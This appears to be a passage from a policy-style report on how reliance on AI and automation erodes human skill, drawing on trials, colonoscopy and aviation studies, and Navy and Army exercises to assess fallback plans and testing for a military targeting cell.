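Newer trials use chatbots, and several include people who never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

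Some of that gap may come from who was excluded. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that people with AI could meet by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed would have scored zero, both groups would have solved about 55 percent. That assumption is extreme, but the uneven exclusions make the first experiment weak evidence on its own.

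The second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. The exclusion rates were almost equal, at about 12 and 13 percent. The gap shrank to six points, 71 percent against 77, which chance alone would rarely produce. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions from practice college admission tests, the AI group solved 76 percent and the control group 89 percent.

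Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who mostly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This does not establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who reported not using it at all solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, even though the two groups had worked under nearly the same conditions. These people were probably more able or more motivated in ways that could not be measured with three easy questions. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

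The control group got practice that the AI group missed, and people used to instant answers may have found the unaided work more tiresome. Neither is skill decay in the ordinary sense, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues emphasize the loss of persistence, but their participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. A soldier under attack has far stronger reasons to persist, so the missed practice is likely to matter more for him.

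Trials with people still learning a skill had similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, the help made the students worse at later unaided work, but a version designed to tutor them avoided part of the harm. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI help could weaken programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some ways of using it preserved learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which shows the missed learning clearly.

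The 124 participants put six objects in order according to a set of logical rules. Everyone worked unaided at first, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then unaided again. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged and lost the participant a fraction of a point. Participants were randomly assigned to help with a small penalty, help with a larger penalty, or no help. All three groups got faster. People who never had help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with the larger penalty by 1.66 and those with the small penalty by 1.32.

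The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only by a lenient statistical standard, so it could easily be due to chance. Accuracy at the end was the same in every group, but people who had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had help. A proportionally similar delay in a targeting cell might be tolerable in a long campaign, but it might also give a launcher time to move before it is hit.

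### Trials that found no harm

Two other experiments from 2026 found no such loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and a short report about a struggling business. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, and better answers earned more money. Randomly chosen participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, both very large gains.

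Everyone then answered questions without AI. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated people who never had it. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Good answers to these questions also earned money, so AI users in the fraction experiments might have done better if they had had something to gain.

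However, the questions were about the same business problem, so someone who had read the assistant's explanation could repeat it. The improvement appeared only in the question that asked participants to state the cause of the trouble in their own words. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling this learning. In a targeting cell, the equivalent would be an analyst who can still explain that morning's targets after the software goes down, which would help for a few hours but not with the next day's new targets.

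Among participants who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent more time than most on the task later scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher than those who spent less. The two groups' answers with AI had been equally good, so a supervisor who saw only the finished work could not have told them apart. This comparison is not randomized either, since participants decided how long to spend.

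Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested whether using an AI coach affected how well people later played without it. Participants played the end of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to fill a 64-square board with their own discs. One group of 111 could consult a coach that had access to the best move, and another 100 people played alone. Those with the coach finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without. Both groups then played two new, similar endings unaided. The people who had used the coach finished with 0.25 more discs on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

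The Othello result is more informative than a null result from a small trial usually is. The data are compatible with anything from 0.58 discs worse to 1.09 discs better, and the bad end of that range is a loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. An effect as large as the 0.42 loss in the reading experiment is therefore hard to reconcile with the Othello result, but the 0.20 loss in the corrected fractions experiment is only just outside the range.

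The study by Li and colleagues has limitations. It screened out skilled players, so its participants had almost no skill to lose. It also required the aided group to send the coach at least five messages, which may have left that group with more diligent people.

Unaided play did not suffer on average, but two other findings should worry a commander who wants to reorganize. After the unaided games, people who had used the coach rated their own success higher than other players rated theirs, although they had played no better. A unit's confidence that it could manage without its software may therefore be poor evidence that it can. Players who did best with the coach also tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). If the same were true of analysts, a force that kept its top performers with AI and let the rest go would be left with some of the people who do worst without it. A single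 game among beginners can't establish that this holds for analysts, but a force could check at little expense by testing its analysts with and without AI before it cuts anyone.

### Following wrong advice

Everyone in the removal trials could see that the AI was gone, so those trials resemble open failures. Experiments in which the aid gives wrong advice are closer to silent failures.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarize, had people make military command-and-control decisions with one of several automated aids or with none. Every aid improved performance when its advice was right, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision. The participants were students, so the experiment doesn't show how trained officers would respond to bad advice.

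Sarter and Schroeder (2001) got a similar result with commercial pilots in a full simulator, again according to Manzey and colleagues. The pilots had to deal with ice forming on the wings or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots responded correctly considerably more often with accurate aids than without an aid, but less often with inaccurate ones. They followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that something did not fit. The harm was again greater with the aid that recommended an action.

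This experiment is also on Jamieson and Skraaning's list of studies with professionals, but the list records only the benefit while the aid was right. There is therefore better evidence that professionals can end up below their unaided level when an aid fails silently than when it is removed. In the earlier experiment, too, wrong predictions made intensive-care nurses perform much worse than they did unaided.

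In two further experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, 21 percent of participants in one and 75 percent in the other accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis of a system fault. Most of them had not checked every reading that would have exposed the error. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip the check, so a clean peacetime record makes silent failure more dangerous. A force can address this by planting errors in training. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behavior more than a period of reliable performance does.

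Ordering people to check would not catch every error. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that some people look at the contradictory readings and discount them, and that others look without taking them in.

Whether an aid leaves a unit worse off depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose analysts make 75 percent of decisions correctly alone, 95 percent with right advice and 45 percent with wrong advice. If 10 percent of the advice is wrong, they get 90 percent of decisions right overall, much better than they do alone. If more than 40 percent is wrong, they do worse than they would alone. Few systems with an error rate that high would pass a peacetime trial, but an enemy with good decoys might push a system's error rate that high for a day.

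### What the comparisons can say about a baseline force

Only a comparison with people who never had the aid bears on the baseline force. The main ones are these:

| Experiment | What happened to the aid | Result, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, corrected version | Removed | 71 percent solved, against 77 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Removed | 76 percent solved, against 89 |
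| Wu and colleagues, logic puzzles, cheap help | Removed | Smaller gain in speed, possibly by chance; equal accuracy |
| Cruces and colleagues, business problem | Removed | Slightly better or no different, on questions about the same problem |
| Li and colleagues, Othello | Removed | No reliable difference |
| Rovira and colleagues, command decisions | Gave wrong advice | Less accurate |
| Sarter and Schroeder, icing | Gave wrong advice | Fewer correct responses |

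The randomized removal trials show that brief AI use can worsen unaided work soon afterwards, but doesn't always. The losses are modest. If the drop from 77 to 71 percent carried over to the hypothetical targeting cell that kept all twenty analysts, they would confirm about 37 targets a day by hand instead of 40. If the cell were cut to five analysts with their skills intact, they would confirm ten a day. No one in these trials lost colleagues or had to work from procedures written around the software, so the trials don't test the two changes that could harm a force the most.

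The figure of 37 could be too high or too low. Participants took the final test within minutes of losing the AI, and some of the effect might fade after an hour of unaided work. A loss that brief would still matter to an air defense crew, but hardly to a staff in a campaign of several weeks. Analysts with years of experience may also keep their skills better than people who have just learned a puzzle. On the other hand, a force might depend on AI for years, rather than the few minutes allowed in the fraction and Othello experiments.

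The AI in the fraction, logic and Othello experiments was also given the right answers, so participants had little reason to check its work. Checking a less accurate system might help its users stay in practice.

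## Skill loss measured in working professionals

Studies in hospitals and airlines can follow experienced professionals who use automation every working day, which short experiments on novices cannot do. But researchers seldom assign the automation at random, so other changes at work may explain their findings. The best-known study of AI and professional skill, which examined colonoscopy, has both this strength and this weakness.

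### Unaided detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

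The main comparison covers only procedures done with the software off. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the roughly three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the output of the hypothetical targeting cell's twenty analysts fell by the same proportion, they would confirm about 32 targets a day by hand instead of 40.

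Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. One possible factor is the mix of patients, who were slightly younger in the later period, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more often male, which raises it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust well for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37 percent of them.

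The doctors' workload also rose. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to treat patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic after it introduced the software. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but nobody recorded how long they spent examining each bowel.

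Detection rates can also drift without any AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomized comparison of American veterans' facilities, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities with the software and fell slightly at those without it. The Polish study had no clinics without AI, so it could not measure this drift, but a slight decline would not explain its six-point drop.

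The procedures with the software on make the result harder to interpret. In those procedures, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any AI. They may have looked less carefully whether the software was on or off, and the software may have made up only part of the difference. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the later rates both with and without the software. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could also be due to chance.

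Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The difference probably has more to do with starting rates than with sex. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average on their own.

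Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas, since they still performed 47 percent of their later procedures without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when working alone, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking the screen. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer et al. (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Three members of the study team replied that the work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

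### Attempts to find the same loss elsewhere

A change in habits should reverse faster than true forgetting, and a Norwegian trial offers some support for this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-authored both this paper and the Polish study.

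The Norwegian study measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval includes a fall as large as 28.3 to about 23 percent.

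Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian figures average over months of work, so they could easily hide a drop in the first few days. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while they had it. They may never have relied on it, in which case their own skills would have had little reason to decline.

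In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years, but they could have improved for other reasons in that time, which might have hidden a loss. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team attributes this gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients. It adds that studies of skill loss in colonoscopy have varied too much in length, population and method to allow firm conclusions.

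The later studies make a lasting loss of six points look less likely, at least after moderate use by experienced doctors, but they provide less evidence about a temporary loss. Sánchez (2026) likewise concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence does not establish how much harm relying on AI causes or how long it lasts.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

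Pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position or decide which navigational step came next. Some were also slow to recognize that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that people can preserve some judgment by closely following what the machine is doing, but the link is only a correlation.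 Nobody had tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so some may always have been weak at these tasks.

Manual flying skills can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. A pilot can lose some precision and still fly acceptably. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings each month, so they get less practice because of their schedules as well as their autopilots.

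An analyst who confirms targets mostly weighs evidence, tracks what has moved and notices when a source is unreliable. This work needs little fine hand control and is closer to what Casner's pilots found difficult. A drone operator who has to steer by hand after losing automatic guidance needs both hand control and these mental skills.

### How fast unused skills fade

The colonoscopy doctors and the pilots all kept some practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 53 articles, is the standard source on skills that people stop using completely. The average loss was close to zero immediately after training and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If skill follows a bell curve, a loss of that size would take an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the original group.

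People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which fits Casner's results, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. An out-of-practice targeting cell might therefore produce nearly as many confirmations as before but get more of them wrong, and a commander who only counted confirmations would miss the decline.

Military evidence also suggests that knowledge fades before practised physical skill. *Staying Sharp* (Wisher, Sabol and Ellis, 1999), a review for the US Army Research Institute, describes reservists recalled for the 1991 Gulf War. Their job knowledge declined mostly within about six months, and their weapons qualification scores mostly after about ten months.

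A worked example requires assumptions that are not in the meta-analysis. If analysts in full practice each confirm an average of two targets a day by hand, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations is 0.56 targets a day, or 28 percent. The example also assumes that this is the loss at exactly 12 months and that analysts lose the same proportion of their remaining skill each month.

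| Time without practice | Targets a day, one analyst | Cell that kept 20 analysts | Cell cut to 5 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 37 | 9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 29 | 7 |
| 24 months | 1.0 | 21 | 5 |

After a year, the cell that kept everyone has a reversion loss of about 11 targets a day, all of it from lost skill. The smaller cell has a reversion loss of about 33, of which 30 come from having fewer people and 3 from lost skill.

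The 24-month row is the least certain. Forgetting often slows down, and if it stopped after the first year, the larger cell would still confirm 29 targets a day instead of 21. If analysts differed less from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the loss at 12 months would be 14 percent. Experienced analysts would probably lose less than those who had recently learned the task. But new enemy decoys could make old skills less useful even if nobody had forgotten anything.

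### Skills that people never learn

A refresher course can help an analyst whose skills have faded, but not one who never learned them. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, calls the first problem "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks sound. The paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanations, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

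Staff turnover can make never-skilling the larger problem within a few years. Suppose five of the twenty analysts leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with the software. After two years without manual practice, the ten remaining original analysts together confirm about ten targets a day by hand. If the newcomers can confirm none, the cell produces a quarter of its old output with the same number of people. A refresher course that fully restored the original ten analysts' skills would raise output to twenty targets a day. After four years, none of the original analysts would be left to retrain, and the force would have to find instructors outside the cell. These figures are a worst case, since most newcomers could probably do some of the work.

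There is little direct evidence of how well people work unaided after learning a job only with AI. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so none had learned only with AI. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and fell to 36.3 percent after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were about the same. Doctors still learning might have been expected to improve between those two periods, which were on average 17 months apart. Without a group of similar doctors who never had AI, it is impossible to tell whether the software held back their learning or they had already reached a plateau.

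Some learning may be lost before a recruit joins. In *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, published by Just Security, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense expects future national security staff to have used generative AI at every stage from kindergarten to their first job. If that use weakens their analytical skills, military courses would have to teach skills that instructors can now take for granted. This is a forecast, and the experiments with AI tutors suggest that the effect depends on how students use the tools.

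Never learning an old skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. Armies have abandoned many skills for the same reason, and some manual targeting procedures may be worth abandoning too. But an enemy, unlike a surgical complication, can adapt by looking for ways to disable a targeting system. A force could safely give up the manual skill if it had a second system that the same attack would not defeat.

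## Exercises and tests with the system switched off

Armed forces can find out how much they depend on a system by switching it off. The US Navy has the longest record of doing this in navigation, where it gave up a manual skill and then spent more than a decade trying to get it back.

### How the Navy dropped and restored celestial navigation

A celestial navigator uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon, then calculates the ship's position from them. By 1995, GPS satellites could give that position within feet. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 1998 and that the fleet ended its training in 2006. But in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, Arneson (2015) says the Academy also stopped in 2006.

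Training in celestial navigation resumed for ship navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015. An Academy instructor quoted in Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) said it returned because "there's no backup". Midshipmen now also study jamming and cyberattacks, although Arneson considers these less likely to cause a navigation failure than ordinary faults in equipment, power supplies or satellites.

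The restored lessons in celestial navigation take up three hours of a third-year course. According to Ocean Navigator, they cover the theory but not the navigator's main work of taking sights with a sextant, which needs practice at sea. In DVIDS's *Written in the Stars*, an enlisted sailor says her first star fix was 40 nautical miles off and that she can now get within 10.

Since 2015 the Navy has also required every ship to complete a set of celestial observations and calculations each day. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that Walter O'Donnell, who teaches the Navy's course for ship navigators, has asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever completed a set. Fewer than half said yes, and most admitted that it was the first thing they dropped when paperwork piled up. The count was informal, but it suggests that a commander who reinstates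 an old procedure can't assume that anyone will practise it.

The Navy has since lengthened the navigators' course from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and ships crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation on the way, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). The extra weeks also cover modern electronic systems. The course's instructors report a 17 percent increase in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students, but this isn't evidence of how well they navigate at sea.

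### Hawaii to California without electronics

The best evidence of how well a crew can navigate without electronic aids is a voyage by the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship, in February 2022. Its bridge crew sailed 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego without GPS, electronic charts or the Navy's software for celestial calculations. The ship was five nautical miles off its track on the first day and stayed within two for the rest of the voyage.

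GPS is accurate to within yards, but a force that never adopted it would not have that accuracy either. Even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles off, according to an instructor quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. By that standard, the Essex did about as well as a ship from a navy that never had GPS, so its reversion loss in accuracy was close to zero.

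O'Donnell and the ship's navigator, Chlaupek, each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge for five days. Calculating positions by hand took three to four hours a day. The crew routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and clouds twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours. A steering error of one degree at 16 knots puts a ship more than three nautical miles off track in 12 hours, so the crew could make only small corrections and then had to wait to see whether those had worked.

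The Essex was also unusually well prepared. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* says bridge officers and enlisted navigators kept practice charts from San Diego to Guam and again from Japan to Hawaii, while they could still check their work against GPS. O'Donnell came aboard to help, and sailors elsewhere on the ship watched its GPS position and would have stepped in if it had strayed ten miles. The voyage shows that a crew can rebuild the skill with months of practice and expert help. To learn how much of the skill an ordinary crew has lost, the Navy would have to switch off the electronics without warning on a ship whose navigator had been skipping the daily practice.

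The Navy could also get help with celestial navigation from outside. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine cadets help Navy knock rust off sextants* describes cadets helping a destroyer's crew get back into practice. A force that lets its manual targeting skills lapse may find that no civilian profession has kept them.

### Jamming a division's new network

In spring 2026 the Army attacked the communications of its own 4th Infantry Division during an exercise in Colorado called Ivy Mass. The division was trying out Next Generation Command and Control, a network that carries data and AI applications from individual soldiers up to corps headquarters. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026), the opposing side had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams. It jammed the division's communications for real but had to simulate GPS jamming because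 of domestic restrictions.

The opposing force got its best results by degrading communications without cutting them off. Soldiers who knew they were under attack switched on equipment that could detect the jamming, but when the network just worked badly, they assumed a fault, left that equipment off and spent their time troubleshooting. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said that the longer a complete outage lasts, the more workarounds a brigade finds, but that a brigade unsure of the cause doesn't commit to a solution. A force that has rehearsed only for complete outages could therefore switch to its fallback far too late, even if the fallback is good.

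The Army also fitted vehicles with a device that imitates an outage without transmitting anything. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) reports that messages up the chain of command about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. Most of that increase probably reflects the extra jamming, but it also suggests that soldiers get little practice dealing with interference in ordinary exercises. The general overseeing the network's development said many of the soldiers were facing electronic attack for the first time in their careers.

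Neither account gives figures for how much worse the division fought under jamming, or compares it with a division that kept the older command systems. The Army ran another experiment in California in July. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the simulation team still hoped to add a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, by the next experiment. On July 29 the Army announced that the network was ready to spread across the force (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

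### Staffs that plan with AI

There appear to be no public results from any 2025 or 2026 exercise in which a force took AI planning or targeting tools away from people who relied on them, or deliberately corrupted the tools' output. Forces may have run such exercises in secret. The closest public evidence comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used AI throughout a training rotation in Louisiana in April 2026.

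Three of the brigade's officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that the staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most brigades manage. Officers devised the plans themselves and used AI to extract tasks from higher orders, draft documents and suggest awkward questions. The tools invented control measures, named the wrong units and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the officers are unlikely to have known about any that everyone missed. The errors were also accidental, not designed by an enemy to be believable.

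The officers acknowledge that their tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment". They recommend rehearsing without the tools, and write that a staff that "cannot plan without its tools" has become dependent on AI rather than adopted it. Their commander says in DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it". Neither account describes a planning cycle with the tools switched off. This staff could probably have managed one, since its officers had learned to plan before the tools arrived.

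### Ranked backups for an AI tool

Armies already plan for lost communications with a ranked list called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). A unit uses the primary method until it fails, then moves down the list. The same approach could work for the hypothetical targeting cell, which here keeps ten analysts in practice as a fallback. The outputs are assumptions.

| Step | Method | What it needs | Targets a day |
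|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | AI software run from a remote data center | Long-distance network, sensor feed | 100 |
| Alternate | Another vendor's model on a server in the command post | Local power, sensor feed | 60 |
| Contingency | Ten analysts reading images themselves | Local power, sensor feed, regular practice | 20 |
| Emergency | Paper maps and voice reports from scouts | Radios or runners, regular practice | 5 |

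The plan also has to specify when to move down. For an open failure, the rule could be ten minutes without a response. Detecting a silent failure requires a regular check. The cell could mix 20 images with known answers into each day's work and stop using the software if it gets five or more wrong. If the software normally makes errors 10 percent of the time, this rule would raise a false alarm on about 4 percent of days. If an attack raised the error rate to 40 percent, the rule would catch it on about 95 percent of days. The check would detect tampering with the software but not a new kind of decoy, because none of the planted images would contain one.

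Decoys are also a reason not to judge the cell's resilience by the number of methods on its list. The first three methods all use the same sensor feed, so an enemy who corrupts it can defeat all three at once. Suppose each method has a 20 percent chance of being defeated. If the three fail independently, the chance of losing them all is 0.8 percent. If 15 of those 20 percentage points come from attacks on the shared feed, the chance rises to about 15 percent, and adding more backups that use the same feed would barely reduce it.

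A shared network or vendor causes the same problem, and the force could lose two methods at once in a dispute with one company. People can be a shared weakness too. If the same five analysts operate every step, a missile strike on their command post could stop all of the steps.

Celestial navigation has this limitation as well. A ship's crew that can do the calculations by hand is protected if the computer fails, but they need a clear sky whether they use software or not. Celestial navigation is still a valuable backup to GPS because the two fail for different reasons, since jamming can block GPS signals and clouds can hide the stars.

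In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, former naval officer Mark Hagerott recounts that in the 1950s the Navy planned to put one large computer on a single ship and have it broadcast to the whole squadron. The Navy judged this too vulnerable and gave every ship its own computer, able to work alone. Hagerott thinks a single military cloud would repeat the mistake in the original plan. He also wants ships to have what his sailors called a "Get-Home Box", a basic electromechanical control that bypasses the advanced electronics and lets the crew steer back to port. The ship could move but not fight, which is about what the emergency row of a PACE plan can offer.

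### What US test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for testing military AI under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how the AI works with its operators and the consequences of the system's errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities. They may also measure how it performs under adversarial attack. A thorough tester could use these provisions to justify switching the AI off and watching what the unit does, but could also meet the requirement on errors by estimating how a wrong answer would affect the mission, without having a crew work manually.

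The manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes the language models the 101st Airborne used to draft orders. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Department said it would extend the manual once test procedures for these technologies matured.

Other guidance covers parts of the problem. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, calls for testing human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning that operators trust a system only as much as its performance warrants. Another Department of Defense guidebook (2025), on autonomous systems, includes adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches the system to a simpler, safer mode if something goes wrong. Runtime assurance can keep a drone from crashing, but it does not preserve an analyst's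 skill.

The manual appears to still be in force. It took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as a broader instruction that replaced all earlier department policy on operational testing, as the U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) notes. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (April 2026) still treats the manual as a current requirement. Courtney also reports that the Pentagon's January memorandum created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could probably waive some of the manual's procedures for a program on a tight schedule.

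### A test that could settle the claim for one unit

A force could test the claim directly by assigning crews at random to three groups.

| Group | For six months | During a test week |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps AI | Works with AI | Works with AI, which gives corrupted output on the last day |
| Loses AI | Works with AI | Works without it |
| Never has AI | Works by hand | Works by hand |

The reversion loss is the difference in performance between crews that lose AI and crews that never had it. Crews that keep AI show how much the force gains while the system works. On the last day, they also show whether a silent failure makes them perform worse than the crews that never had AI.

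All three groups need the same budget. If the force plans to cut its cells from twenty analysts to five, both AI groups should have five, and the crews without AI should have as many analysts as the same money would pay for. If every crew had the same number of people, the test would measure lost skill but not the redundancy lost by cutting staff. Both AI groups should also follow the procedures the force plans to use with the software, and include some newcomers trained only with it.

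The main measure would be the number of targets each crew correctly confirms per day. Graders who don't know which crew did the work should also count decoys and civilian objects confirmed by mistake, since an out-of-practice crew may work quickly but make errors. They should record how long each crew takes to notice a system failure, to confirm its first correct target afterwards and to return to its previous output. Every crew needs fresh targets during the test week, so no one can succeed by remembering the AI's earlier results.

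The number of crews depends on how small a loss the force wants to detect. For a conventional test at the 5 percent significance level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

15.7 / d²

crews, where d is the loss divided by the standard deviation of crews' output. Suppose all crews have five analysts and confirm ten targets a day by hand on average, with a standard deviation of two. To detect a loss of one target a day, d is 0.5 and each group needs 63 crews. That is 189 crews and 945 analysts, far more than any one unit has.

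Having every crew take the test by hand before the six months begin would cut the number of crews needed by about half, to around 32 a group, if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones. With ten crews in each group, the test could reliably detect a loss of roughly two targets in ten. A decline of 28 percent, the rough estimate for analysts who go a year without practice, would show up clearly. Detecting the much larger loss from cutting twenty analysts to five would take only a few crews.

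A small test that finds no significant difference could still have missed a loss large enough to matter, unless its confidence interval rules one out. Approval for the crews without AI may also be hard to get, because exercises that do not meaningfully use AI now face a funding review.

### Why an hour without the system is too short

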